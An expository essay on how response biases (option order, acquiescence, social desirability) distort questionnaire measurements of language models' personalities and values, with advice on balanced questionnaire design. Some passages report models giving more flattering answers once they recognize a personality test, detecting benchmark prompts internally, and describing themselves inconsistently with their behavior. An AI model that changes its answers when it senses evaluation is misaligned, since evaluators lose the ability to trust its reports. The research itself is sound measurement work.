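A simpler reason to doubt that models learn option-order effects from people is that published surveys mostly report how many people chose each answer, and seldom how the answers differed between people who saw the options in different orders. A model could learn from such text that most people say they are honest, but it would have little chance to learn that people favor the top of a printed list. Rupprecht and colleagues also found a recency effect in all nine of their models, which is the opposite of people's tendency to favor earlier options in written questions.

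### Giving the approved answer

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will view favorably. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces it to the psychologist Allen Edwards, who in 1953 described it as a relationship between how desirable a trait seems and how likely people are to endorse it. The bias therefore depends on what the item says, unlike a preference for "A" or for high numbers. It also isn't obviously a way of saving effort, because in Tourangeau and Rasinski's account, respondents who want to look respectable adjust their answers in the final step, after forming a judgment.

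Because it depends on content, reversed items don't remove it. In the model of an answer used by Meyer and colleagues, let $d_j$ be how flattering it is to agree with item $j$, and let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly respondent $i$ responds to flattery:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + \lambda_i d_j + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

For agreeableness, agreeing with a forward-keyed item is flattering and agreeing with a reverse-keyed one is unflattering. If the items are all about equally strong in this respect, $d_j = \delta k_j$ for some positive $\delta$, and

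$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i + \lambda_i\delta - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The trait estimate now includes the desirability term. Suppose a model's agreeableness is 3.2 and desirability adds 0.8. Its answers will average 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones, which gives a trait estimate of 4 instead of 3.2 and a response bias estimate of zero.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a way to make the effect visible. They gave models a 100-item personality test in batches, each in a new conversation, and varied the number of items per batch. Their idea was that a model seeing more items would be more likely to recognize a personality test. These are GPT-4's scores on a five-point scale:

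| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. With ten items at a time, the shift was 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five random items as coming from a personality test with over 90% accuracy.

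Larger batches also let a model see more related items at once, which could make its answers more uniform even if it doesn't recognize a test. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers even with one item per conversation, by about as much as showing it five items at once. This supports Salecha and colleagues' preferred explanation, that models change their answers when they recognize a test.

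They also checked for acquiescence. When they reversed every item, the shift was 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 when every item was forward-keyed. Pure acquiescence would have reversed the direction of most of the shifts, and pure desirability would have left their size unchanged. If the two effects simply add up, the desirability part is about halfway between, at 0.85. (This is rough, because the reversed items contained negations, which models may handle differently.)

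These models are old, but newer ones also describe themselves favorably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 scored higher than people on conscientiousness (4.69 vs. 3.55), lower on neuroticism (2.11 vs. 3.04), and about the same on extraversion. Changing how much it reasoned made little difference to its average scores, which is evidence against the flattering answers being a shortcut.

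*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested the dependence on content more directly. Nine models played invented people and answered under instructions either to be honest or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress significantly changed all 45 scores (five traits for each of nine models). It significantly changed only 4 of the 45 when the models instead compared pairs of equally desirable statements, where favoring either one did little to make a model look good. Because the models were told to impress, this doesn't show how much they flatter themselves by default.

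Meyer and colleagues doubt that sycophancy, a tendency to please the user that training can produce, explains their results. If sycophancy made models agree with everything, the biases should mostly point toward agreement, but some models leaned toward the low end of the scale. If it made models describe themselves favorably, it would appear in the trait estimates, not in the bias. This is a good argument against the idea that something pushes all models in the same direction. It doesn't rule out training as the cause, since different companies' training could push models in different directions, and the study included no base models.

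Their trait estimates may also have clustered near the midpoint because they asked only one item per conversation. GPT-4's scores were also close to the midpoint when it was asked one item at a time, and shifted toward socially desirable answers only in larger batches. Putting a whole questionnaire in one prompt may therefore make a model's personality appear more pronounced, partly because of social desirability bias.

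### People and models judging the same cases

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) compared people and eleven models in four experiments that used vignettes, which are short descriptions of a person or situation. The vignettes varied in several details at once, which makes it harder for people to tell that the researcher is interested in prejudice. In one experiment, respondents acted as landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property.

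On the five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. None of the six instruction-tuned models rated them noticeably lower, and four rated them higher, by 0.05 to 0.15 points. In Llama 70B, the difference changed from −0.18 in the base model to +0.05 in the tuned model, as one would expect if further training taught the model to respond favorably. In Mistral, the difference was already +0.17 in the base model, though base models gave many unusable answers.

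The models favored marginalized groups in only some tests. Weeber and colleagues also gave them questions that lacked the information needed to answer, so "can't tell" was correct. When the models guessed, all eleven chose the stereotypical answer more often overall. The researchers conclude that explicit words such as "trans" trigger approved answers that models learned in further training, so hiding a study's purpose doesn't help with models as it does with people.

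This fits the evidence better than satisficing, which doesn't explain why a shortcut would favor one social group. But Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the models' training or internal workings. Their claim that instruction tuning reduces stereotyping on the unanswerable questions also holds only for the Qwen models. The tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 8B had higher overall stereotype scores than the base versions.

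### Noticing the test

A model can react to a word like "trans" without knowing that it is in a study. To test whether models can tell, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the internal activity of six open models for a signal that separated benchmark prompts from real users' requests. Given one prompt of each kind, the best signal in each model identified the benchmark more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign that it suspected a test. In the two models with published training stages, the signal was already present before instruction tuning.

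A model can recognize a test without answering differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behavior hardly changed when the models stated that they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues used prompts from mathematics, factual and honesty tests, which differ from ordinary requests in style as well as purpose. Test recognition is a plausible cause of flattering answers on famous personality questionnaires, but these findings don't justify assuming it for every values survey.

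Contreras's results suggest that training can shape how models describe themselves without shaping how they behave. Models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their replies. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Self-descriptions matched people's ratings somewhat better on wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40.

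### Whether models can satisfice at all

"Satisficing" suggests a respondent with a goal, a standard for what is good enough, and effort to save. A model may have none of these. When it answers in a single token, a careless answer takes as much computation as a careful one. *Personality testing of large language models* says more generally that a model's questionnaire answers could come from self-reflection, unconscious processing of language or chance, and that researchers can't be sure which.

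The usual reply is to define satisficing functionally. On this definition, a model satisfices if its answer depends on surface features of the question and would depend on them less if the model did more of the relevant work. The model doesn't need to want anything or find anything tiring. Okada and colleagues similarly treat personality scores as response tendencies under standard prompts, not as evidence of a human-like inner disposition.

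A functional definition is enough to make the theory testable, but it gives something up. Motivation drops out unless text in the prompt can stand in for it. The definition also needs some standard for a better answer, and if a model has no settled attitude there may not be one. (Huang's ratings could supply a standard, since a yes-or-no answer can depart from the model's own stance on the dilemma.)

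Researchers therefore have to justify calling a bias satisficing in each case. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to choose the affirmative answer is a reasonable candidate, because it appeared with every set of labels Huang tried and shrank with more reasoning. Sonnet 4.6's tendency to favor an answer word is not, because it persisted with reasoning. Huang gives these effects neutral names, such as "position" and "word", which seems the better default until someone has tested the cause.

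The objection about effort is weaker for models that can decide how much to write before answering. With reasoning set to low, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's calls, and Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. These models skipped work they could have done, which is closer to human satisficing than a one-token answer is. A "low reasoning" condition in an experiment may therefore contain hardly any reasoning.

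### Predictions of each explanation

"Bias" in this table means the strength of the pull in log-odds, so that a closer choice doesn't count as more bias.

| Explanation | Harder question | More reasoning | Labels C and D instead of A and B | Most distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | More bias | Less bias | No change | Reasoning helps most on hard questions |
| No attitude | No particular change | Answers no more consistent | No change | Ratings, choices and free text disagree |
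| Conflicting considerations | No particular change | Depends on what comes up | No change | Related earlier questions shift even careful answers |
| Options as information | More bias if the question is vague | Same bias or more | No change | Bias disappears if the prompt explains that the layout is arbitrary |
| Learned preference for a token or position | No change | No change | Bias changes if it was toward the letter | Bias appears even without a question |
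| Imitation of people | More bias where people find the question hard | No particular change | No change | Bias matches people's in direction and rough size |
| Social desirability | No particular change | Little change | No change | Answers favor the approved side on reversed items too |

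## Measuring a model's values despite response bias

Researchers can correct for part of a response bias without knowing its cause. For example, averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options reduces a bias toward the first option, whether that bias comes from satisficing or from training. Correction matters most when comparing models, because their biases differ so much that an uncorrected questionnaire can rank them in the wrong order.

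Suppose that models P and Q take a questionnaire about support for equality, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer, forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Mean answer, reverse-keyed items before recoding | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Score from forward-keyed items only | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Score from reverse-keyed items only | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Balanced score | 3.9 | 3.3 |
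| Bias estimate | +0.3 | +1.1 |

The last two rows use the formulas from the section on reversed items, which separate trait from bias. A researcher who used only forward-keyed items would report that Q supports equality more than P does. But Q also tends to agree with statements against equality, and P's balanced score is well above Q's.

Forward-keyed items alone put the two models in the wrong order here because the difference in bias (0.8) is larger than the difference in the trait (0.6). If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is the trait plus $(1-2p)$ times the bias, so the models tie when one item in eight is reversed. On a ten-item questionnaire, reversing one item leaves Q ahead, 4.18 to 4.14. Reversing two puts P ahead, but by 0.12 instead of the 0.6 difference in the trait. As Meyer and colleagues point out, someone could give a biased model almost any profile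 by choosing which items to include.

### What changes of format do to published scores

Rankings of real models reverse too. Merzlyakova and colleagues asked their 158 opinion questions about gender in three formats: multiple choice, ratings of agreement with a statement made from each option, and free text that another model matched to the options. They then measured how far each model's answers were from those of the US public, on a scale where 0 means an identical spread of answers:

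| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement ratings | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.317 | 0.171 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.409 |

Mistral is the closest to the public in multiple choice and the furthest from it in agreement ratings. Gemma is the other way round.

All three models look more like the public when they rate statements, but part of the resemblance comes from how the ratings are converted to percentages. The researchers averaged a model's agreement with each statement and divided by the total, to make the results comparable to survey percentages. Suppose a model's agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for "no difference" and 0.45 for each of two other options. In multiple choice it would presumably pick "no difference" nearly every time, but its ratings convert to 50%, 25% and 25%, which looks much more like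 a population whose members disagree. A model that agreed equally with everything would get an even split, so acquiescence can make a model seem more representative than it is.

The ranking of the same three models also reversed between multiple choice and free text on a test of gender stereotypes. Some of its questions, such as who is bad at math, came without the information needed to answer them. The score for these questions runs from −100 to 100 and is high if a model often guesses and its guesses follow the stereotype. Mistral had the highest score in multiple choice (16.4) and the lowest in free text (1.4), where it nearly always said that it couldn't tell. Gemma went from the lowest (10.8) to the highest (9.2). Within multiple choice, changing only the order of the options moved one of Mistral's scores from 7.4 to 30.7. These are small models, and larger ones may give more consistent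 results.

*GYROval*, Didenko and colleagues' test of cultural values, covers 20 models, most of them much larger. It has 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. In half of them, the model chooses between sacred and secular values, and in the other half between obedience and "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. Both axes come from research with the World Values Survey. A model's score is the share of its answers in which it chooses the secular or emancipative option. The scenarios cover seven themes and four roles, in which the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf, or judges what another person did.

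Averaged over the models, the score was 0.797 when they judged another person's behavior and 0.573 when they acted as agents. It ranged from 0.756 on family matters to 0.549 on scientific ones. These differences needn't be response bias, because a person can think that others should be free to break with tradition and still be cautious when deciding for them. But they make an overall score depend heavily on which roles and themes a questionnaire includes.

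Didenko and colleagues also checked whether the models kept the same ranking. In the table, the figure in brackets is the highest correlation that perfectly stable models would be expected to reach, given how few scenarios there are for each role or theme:

| What changed | Shift in score | Average rank correlation, obedient–emancipative | Average rank correlation, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|
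| Role | 0.224 between extremes | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |
| Theme | 0.207 between extremes | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| English or Russian | 0.03–0.04 for the average model | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Temperature | Not significant | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |

Didenko and colleagues conclude that the test preserves the order of the models. This is fair for language and temperature, and for the extremes of the ranking, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. The conclusion seems too strong for the effect of role on the sacred–secular axis. Models in the middle of the ranking moved a long way between roles. T-Lite went from 19th in one role to 4th in another on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the secular one. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Trhlik and colleagues of nine models' emotions and personality traits in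 five settings, which found about as much agreement (an average rank correlation of roughly 0.58) and concluded that rankings depend on the setting.

The larger problem with *GYROval* is that it always lists the two options in the same order. An automatic check could tell which option was the secular or emancipative one in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of these (91.5%) it came second. Suppose that a model has no leaning either way, but takes the second option regardless of content in 40% of scenarios. If the remaining scenarios have the same layout, it will score

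$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.915 = 0.67$$

which is about the average of the 20 models. Such a model would also look very stable, because changing the language or the temperature doesn't move the options. A constant pull toward the second option wouldn't by itself explain why the scores differ between roles. It could explain part of the difference between models, whose overall scores ran from 0.551 to 0.839.

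Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but the records don't include the pilot's sample size or the size of the effects. They plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped.

Röttger and colleagues found that political scores also depend on wording. The most discouraging figure comes from *STONIC*, a study of value measurement that Didenko and colleagues review. It compared the values implied by a model's answers to a 40-item questionnaire with those implied by the same model's free-text responses to situations, and found a median rank correlation of 0.04.

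### A questionnaire that allows for bias

No format is free of bias, so a researcher has to vary the format and measure how the answers change. It helps to start with answer options that describe positions on the issue. For example, the researcher can ask whether the government should do much more, somewhat more, about the same, somewhat less or much less to reduce income differences, instead of asking for agreement with "The government should do more to reduce income differences".

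Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, explain why response options that name the attitude should help people. To answer an agree–disagree question, a respondent has to work out what the statement measures, decide where they stand, and then translate that position into a degree of agreement. Options that name the attitude remove the translation step. They also avoid the ambiguity of disagreement. In Saris and colleagues' example, a man disagrees with "I like my wife" because he loves her. Similarly, someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or happy all the time.

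They tested this with telephone interviews around the 1998 Dutch election. Before the election, about 530 people answered agree–disagree questions about voting, and half of them got the opposite statements. Afterwards, they answered questions such as "How important is it that many citizens vote in elections?", with options from "very important" to "very unimportant". For this question, reliability (the share of an answer's variation that isn't random error) was 0.88, compared with 0.46 and 0.36 for the two agree–disagree versions. For a question about being ashamed of not voting, it was 0.87, compared with 0.44 and 0.61. A third question had very low reliability in every format.

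The timing may explain some of the gap, since people may have had firmer views about voting right after they had voted or failed to. But a second study, which asked everything in one interview, also found agree–disagree questions less reliable. It is less clear how much changing the format helps with a model. Answer options that name the attitude avoid the word "agree", but a model can still prefer the first option or high numbers. Saris and colleagues raise a similar worry about people, that if those who acquiesce have no opinion, better options may only make them choose at random.

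The questionnaire therefore still needs items keyed in both directions. Neither item on income differences needs the word "not", since the reverse-keyed one could ask whether the differences should be much larger, somewhat larger, about the same, somewhat smaller or much smaller. A supporter of equality should choose "much more" on the forward-keyed item and "much smaller" on the reverse-keyed one, whereas a model biased toward words for large amounts will choose "much more" and "much larger".

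To measure preferences for positions and labels, the researcher should list each scale from either end and, independently, number its points upward or downward. That makes four layouts per question. For scenarios with two options, like those in *GYROval*, a midpoint and reverse keying don't apply, but two simple checks do. Over both orders combined, a model without position bias chooses the second option half the time, and the share of scenarios on which its choice flips with the order indicates how many of its answers depend on position. (As with other order effects, the flips found by simply repeating the question have to be subtracted.)

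Merzlyakova and colleagues' results are a reason to avoid two-point agreement scales. Models' answers were much further from the public's on these scales than on longer ones. Reversing the direction of a two-point scale changed Llama's distance from the public by 0.137, about as much as switching from multiple choice to ratings. The results changed much less on scales with four or more points.

### Wordings and repeats

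Balancing the layout doesn't remove the influence of other text in the prompt. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories before moral questions, describing things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. For questions with two courses of action, they averaged each model's probabilities over both orders of the options. On dilemmas without a clearly right answer, the stories still moved the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

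On easier questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the better action by up to 30 points compared with no story, but by at most 9 points compared with an emotionally neutral story. So the largest effect seems to come mostly from adding any story, and only partly from its mood. Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, but the fourth was GPT-4.1.

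A researcher should therefore use several wordings of each question, and perhaps several harmless introductions, instead of asking a single version many times. Suppose that different wordings of an item shift a model's average answer with a variance of $\sigma_w^2$, and that repeated answers to one wording vary with a variance of $\sigma_r^2$. With $W$ wordings and $R$ answers to each, the variance of the item's overall average is

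$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}$$

Repeating a question in the same wording reduces only the error from variation between repeated answers. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points both between wordings and between repeated answers to the same wording, 60 answers to one wording give a standard error of 0.40, while 12 answers to each of five wordings give 0.19. Doubling the number of answers to 24 per wording lowers it only to 0.18.

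*GYROval* is an extreme case of how little repeats can add. Most of its models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature 0, and the answers were nearly always the same. If $n$ is the number of answers per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, it takes $1 + (n-1)\rho$ answers to provide as much information as one independent answer. With 30 answers and the median correlation of 0.985, that is about 29.6, so the 6,750 answers from a typical model provided only as much information as about 228 independent ones. Didenko and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis for this reason. They also cite an experiment in which varying the order of options gave slightly better agreement than repeating the prompt for the same money (62.5% compared with 60.9% for GPT-4).

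At temperatures above 0, some repetition still helps show how strong a preference is, unless the researcher can read the model's probabilities. Contreras found that seven models' average answers over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 with the averages calculated from their probabilities.

### Counting the calls and reporting the result

Suppose that the questionnaire has ten items, five keyed in each direction. With five wordings of each item, two directions for the list, two directions for the numbers and three repeats, the forced-choice part needs

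$$10 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 600$$

calls to the model, each in a new conversation.

The researcher should also ask the same questions without options or an instruction to choose. These have no layout to vary, so asking ten questions in five wordings, three times each, adds $10 \times 5 \times 3 = 150$ calls. The total is then 750 calls per model, or 15,000 for 20 models, about a tenth of the number *GYROval* used in English. With access to probabilities, 200 calls would be enough for the forced-choice part. Writing the fifty wordings and checking that people understand the five wordings of each question in the same way is probably more work than running them.

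A person or a model then has to read each free answer and record whether it takes a side, argues for both sides or declines. Merzlyakova and colleagues used a model, which sometimes classified an answer as undecided when it wasn't, so people should at least check a sample of the model's classifications.

The calculation starts with the average answer to each item over all wordings and layouts. The forward and reverse means of these averages give the balanced score and the bias. Because the layouts are balanced, this bias no longer includes a simple pull toward one end of the list or toward high numbers, which the researcher can calculate separately by comparing layouts. For P and Q, a report might look like this, with made-up figures in the last three rows:

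| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced score | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Remaining bias | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Average change in answers when the list runs the other way | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Range of balanced scores over five wordings | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Free answers that take the same side as the forced ones | 85% | 40% |

P's score describes its answers fairly well. Q's answers depend so much on the format that it would be a mistake to call it a moderate because of its 3.3. It would be better to report that the questionnaire didn't establish Q's position.

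The standard error of a score should be calculated from the variation between the ten items, since 600 answers to ten items aren't 600 independent pieces of evidence. To compare two models, the researcher can take the difference between their scores on each item, which removes the variation caused by some items being easier to endorse than others. Even so, ten items will distinguish only models whose scores are fairly far apart.

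### The dispute over reversed items

In *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser argue against relying on reversed items to deal with acquiescence. Writers often reverse an item by adding "not", which makes it harder to understand and so adds error. And someone who agrees with everything scores at the midpoint of a balanced scale, which may not reflect their actual view. Krosnick and Presser would rather avoid agree–disagree questions altogether.

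The evidence that negation causes people to make errors is strong. Saris and colleagues cite an experiment in which people got 35% of true-or-false statements like "6 is not an even number" wrong, compared with 2% of statements without "not". In their own Dutch survey, adding "not" lowered reliability from 0.46 to 0.36 on one question and from 0.61 to 0.44 on another.

The objection about the midpoint also applies to models, and can invalidate the comparison between P and Q. The balanced scores of 3.9 and 3.3 assume that bias adds a fixed amount to every answer. Suppose instead that Q ignores the content of 75% of the items, giving them an average answer of 4.47, and answers the other 25% by content, with a trait of 4.2. Its means will again be 4.4 and 3.8. P's means fit a model that answers 5 to 15% of the items regardless of content and has a trait of 4.06 on the rest. If so, Q supports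 equality slightly more than P on the items it answers by content, and balanced scoring has ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Meyer and colleagues would reply that a researcher who used only forward-keyed items would never discover the problem. Means of 4.2 and 4.4 look like two clear and similar sets of values, and the researcher couldn't tell from them whether the trait or the bias was strong. Meyer and colleagues therefore recommend either fully balanced questionnaires or a statistical model that estimates the bias.

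Both sides can be right because they are solving different problems. Krosnick and Presser's advice is good for writing questions that get a more accurate answer from each respondent. Reversed items are better for diagnosis. They can show that a model isn't responding to the content of the questions, but not how it would have answered if it were.

The case for reversed items is also much stronger for models than for people. In Meyer and colleagues' personality data, bias accounted for most of the differences between models but only a small part of the differences between people. A human survey may therefore lose more from confusing reversed items than it gains by detecting bias.

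Opposites that don't use "not" are hard to find. "Equality is important" and "Personal freedom is important" are easy to read, but someone can sincerely value both, and the formulas would count that as bias. Pairs like "more" government action and "larger" income differences come closer, though a respondent could still want smaller differences without wanting the government to produce them. A researcher can check a pair by giving it to people known to answer carefully. If many of them endorse both items, the items aren't opposites.

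Meyer and colleagues suggest another approach, keeping the wording of the items but reversing the response scale on only half of them. This would separate the trait from a preference for high numbers or for one end of the list. It takes little effort and is worth trying, but nobody seems to have tested it, and it wouldn't detect a tendency to agree with whatever the statement says.

### Whether answers predict behavior

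A model's answers can be free of response bias and still not predict what it does. In the most thorough test, Contreras gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about their own behavior. Earlier tests had used personality questionnaires written for people, so any mismatch between answers and behavior might have been due to the questions. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as agreeing with users too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to rate, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 were scenarios with four options. Each model answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

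A statistical analysis sorted 100 of the rating items into five traits:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution, and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (originality and confident opinions)
- verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help)

By the usual standards this is an excellent questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every trait, and the models' scores were almost the same from one half of the runs to the other. Response bias was also fairly small, with a gap between forward and reverse items of at most 0.22 for each trait. (Boldness and verbosity kept too few reversed items for this to be much of a check.)

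To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that gave models an opportunity to show these traits without requiring it, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that none of them rated models from its own developer. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

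| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and models largely agreed when they rated the 25 models' behavior, but the models' descriptions of themselves were largely unrelated to either set of ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

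Noise in the human ratings explains only some of this. A score can't correlate perfectly with a noisy measure, and Contreras estimated that the highest correlations these ratings allowed were between 0.55 and 0.78. Correcting for noise raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but leaves those for the other four traits between −0.18 and +0.26. Noise is least able to explain the result for guardedness, where people's ratings were most reliable but the correlation was still slightly negative.

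With only 25 models, the result for any single trait is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is −0.18 to 0.70 for verbosity, and for boldness it reaches 0.47. The average across traits is more precise, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate relationship overall. Simple counts gave similar results. Models that described themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably longer replies (a correlation of 0.12), though they offered further help somewhat more often (0.35).

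The results for responsiveness suggest that using language models to check a questionnaire can be misleading. Self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings, which would look like decent evidence that the questionnaire works, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behavior. If a single quality lay behind all three measures, the correlation with people's ratings should have been at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. Differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't explain the shortfall. It could be chance, or models might share an idea of a good assistant that affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

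One possible reason for the gap is that training shapes a model's self-descriptions more than its behavior. Another is that a questionnaire makes a model respond differently than it does in ordinary conversation. Twenty requests are also a small sample of behavior, and someone using a model for programming or legal work might see different traits.

The study is about habits of conversation, not values, but Didenko and colleagues cite similar evidence on values. Kovač and colleagues found that the values models expressed correlated below 0.3 with what the models did in a donation task. Shen and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 between the weight a model gave to a value and its ratings of actions that expressed that value, and some weren't significant.

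A questionnaire may predict behavior better if its questions resemble the situation of interest. In *GYROval*, models chose emancipative options much less often as agents than as judges of other people, so asking what someone else should have done is a poor way to find out how a model will act for a user. To study how a model trades freedom against equality, a researcher could have it draft admissions rules for a school or divide a budget between neighborhoods, vary details of the tasks that shouldn't matter, and have people who don't know its questionnaire scores rate the results. The researcher would need perhaps 50 models to confirm a correlation as large as the one Contreras found for verbosity.
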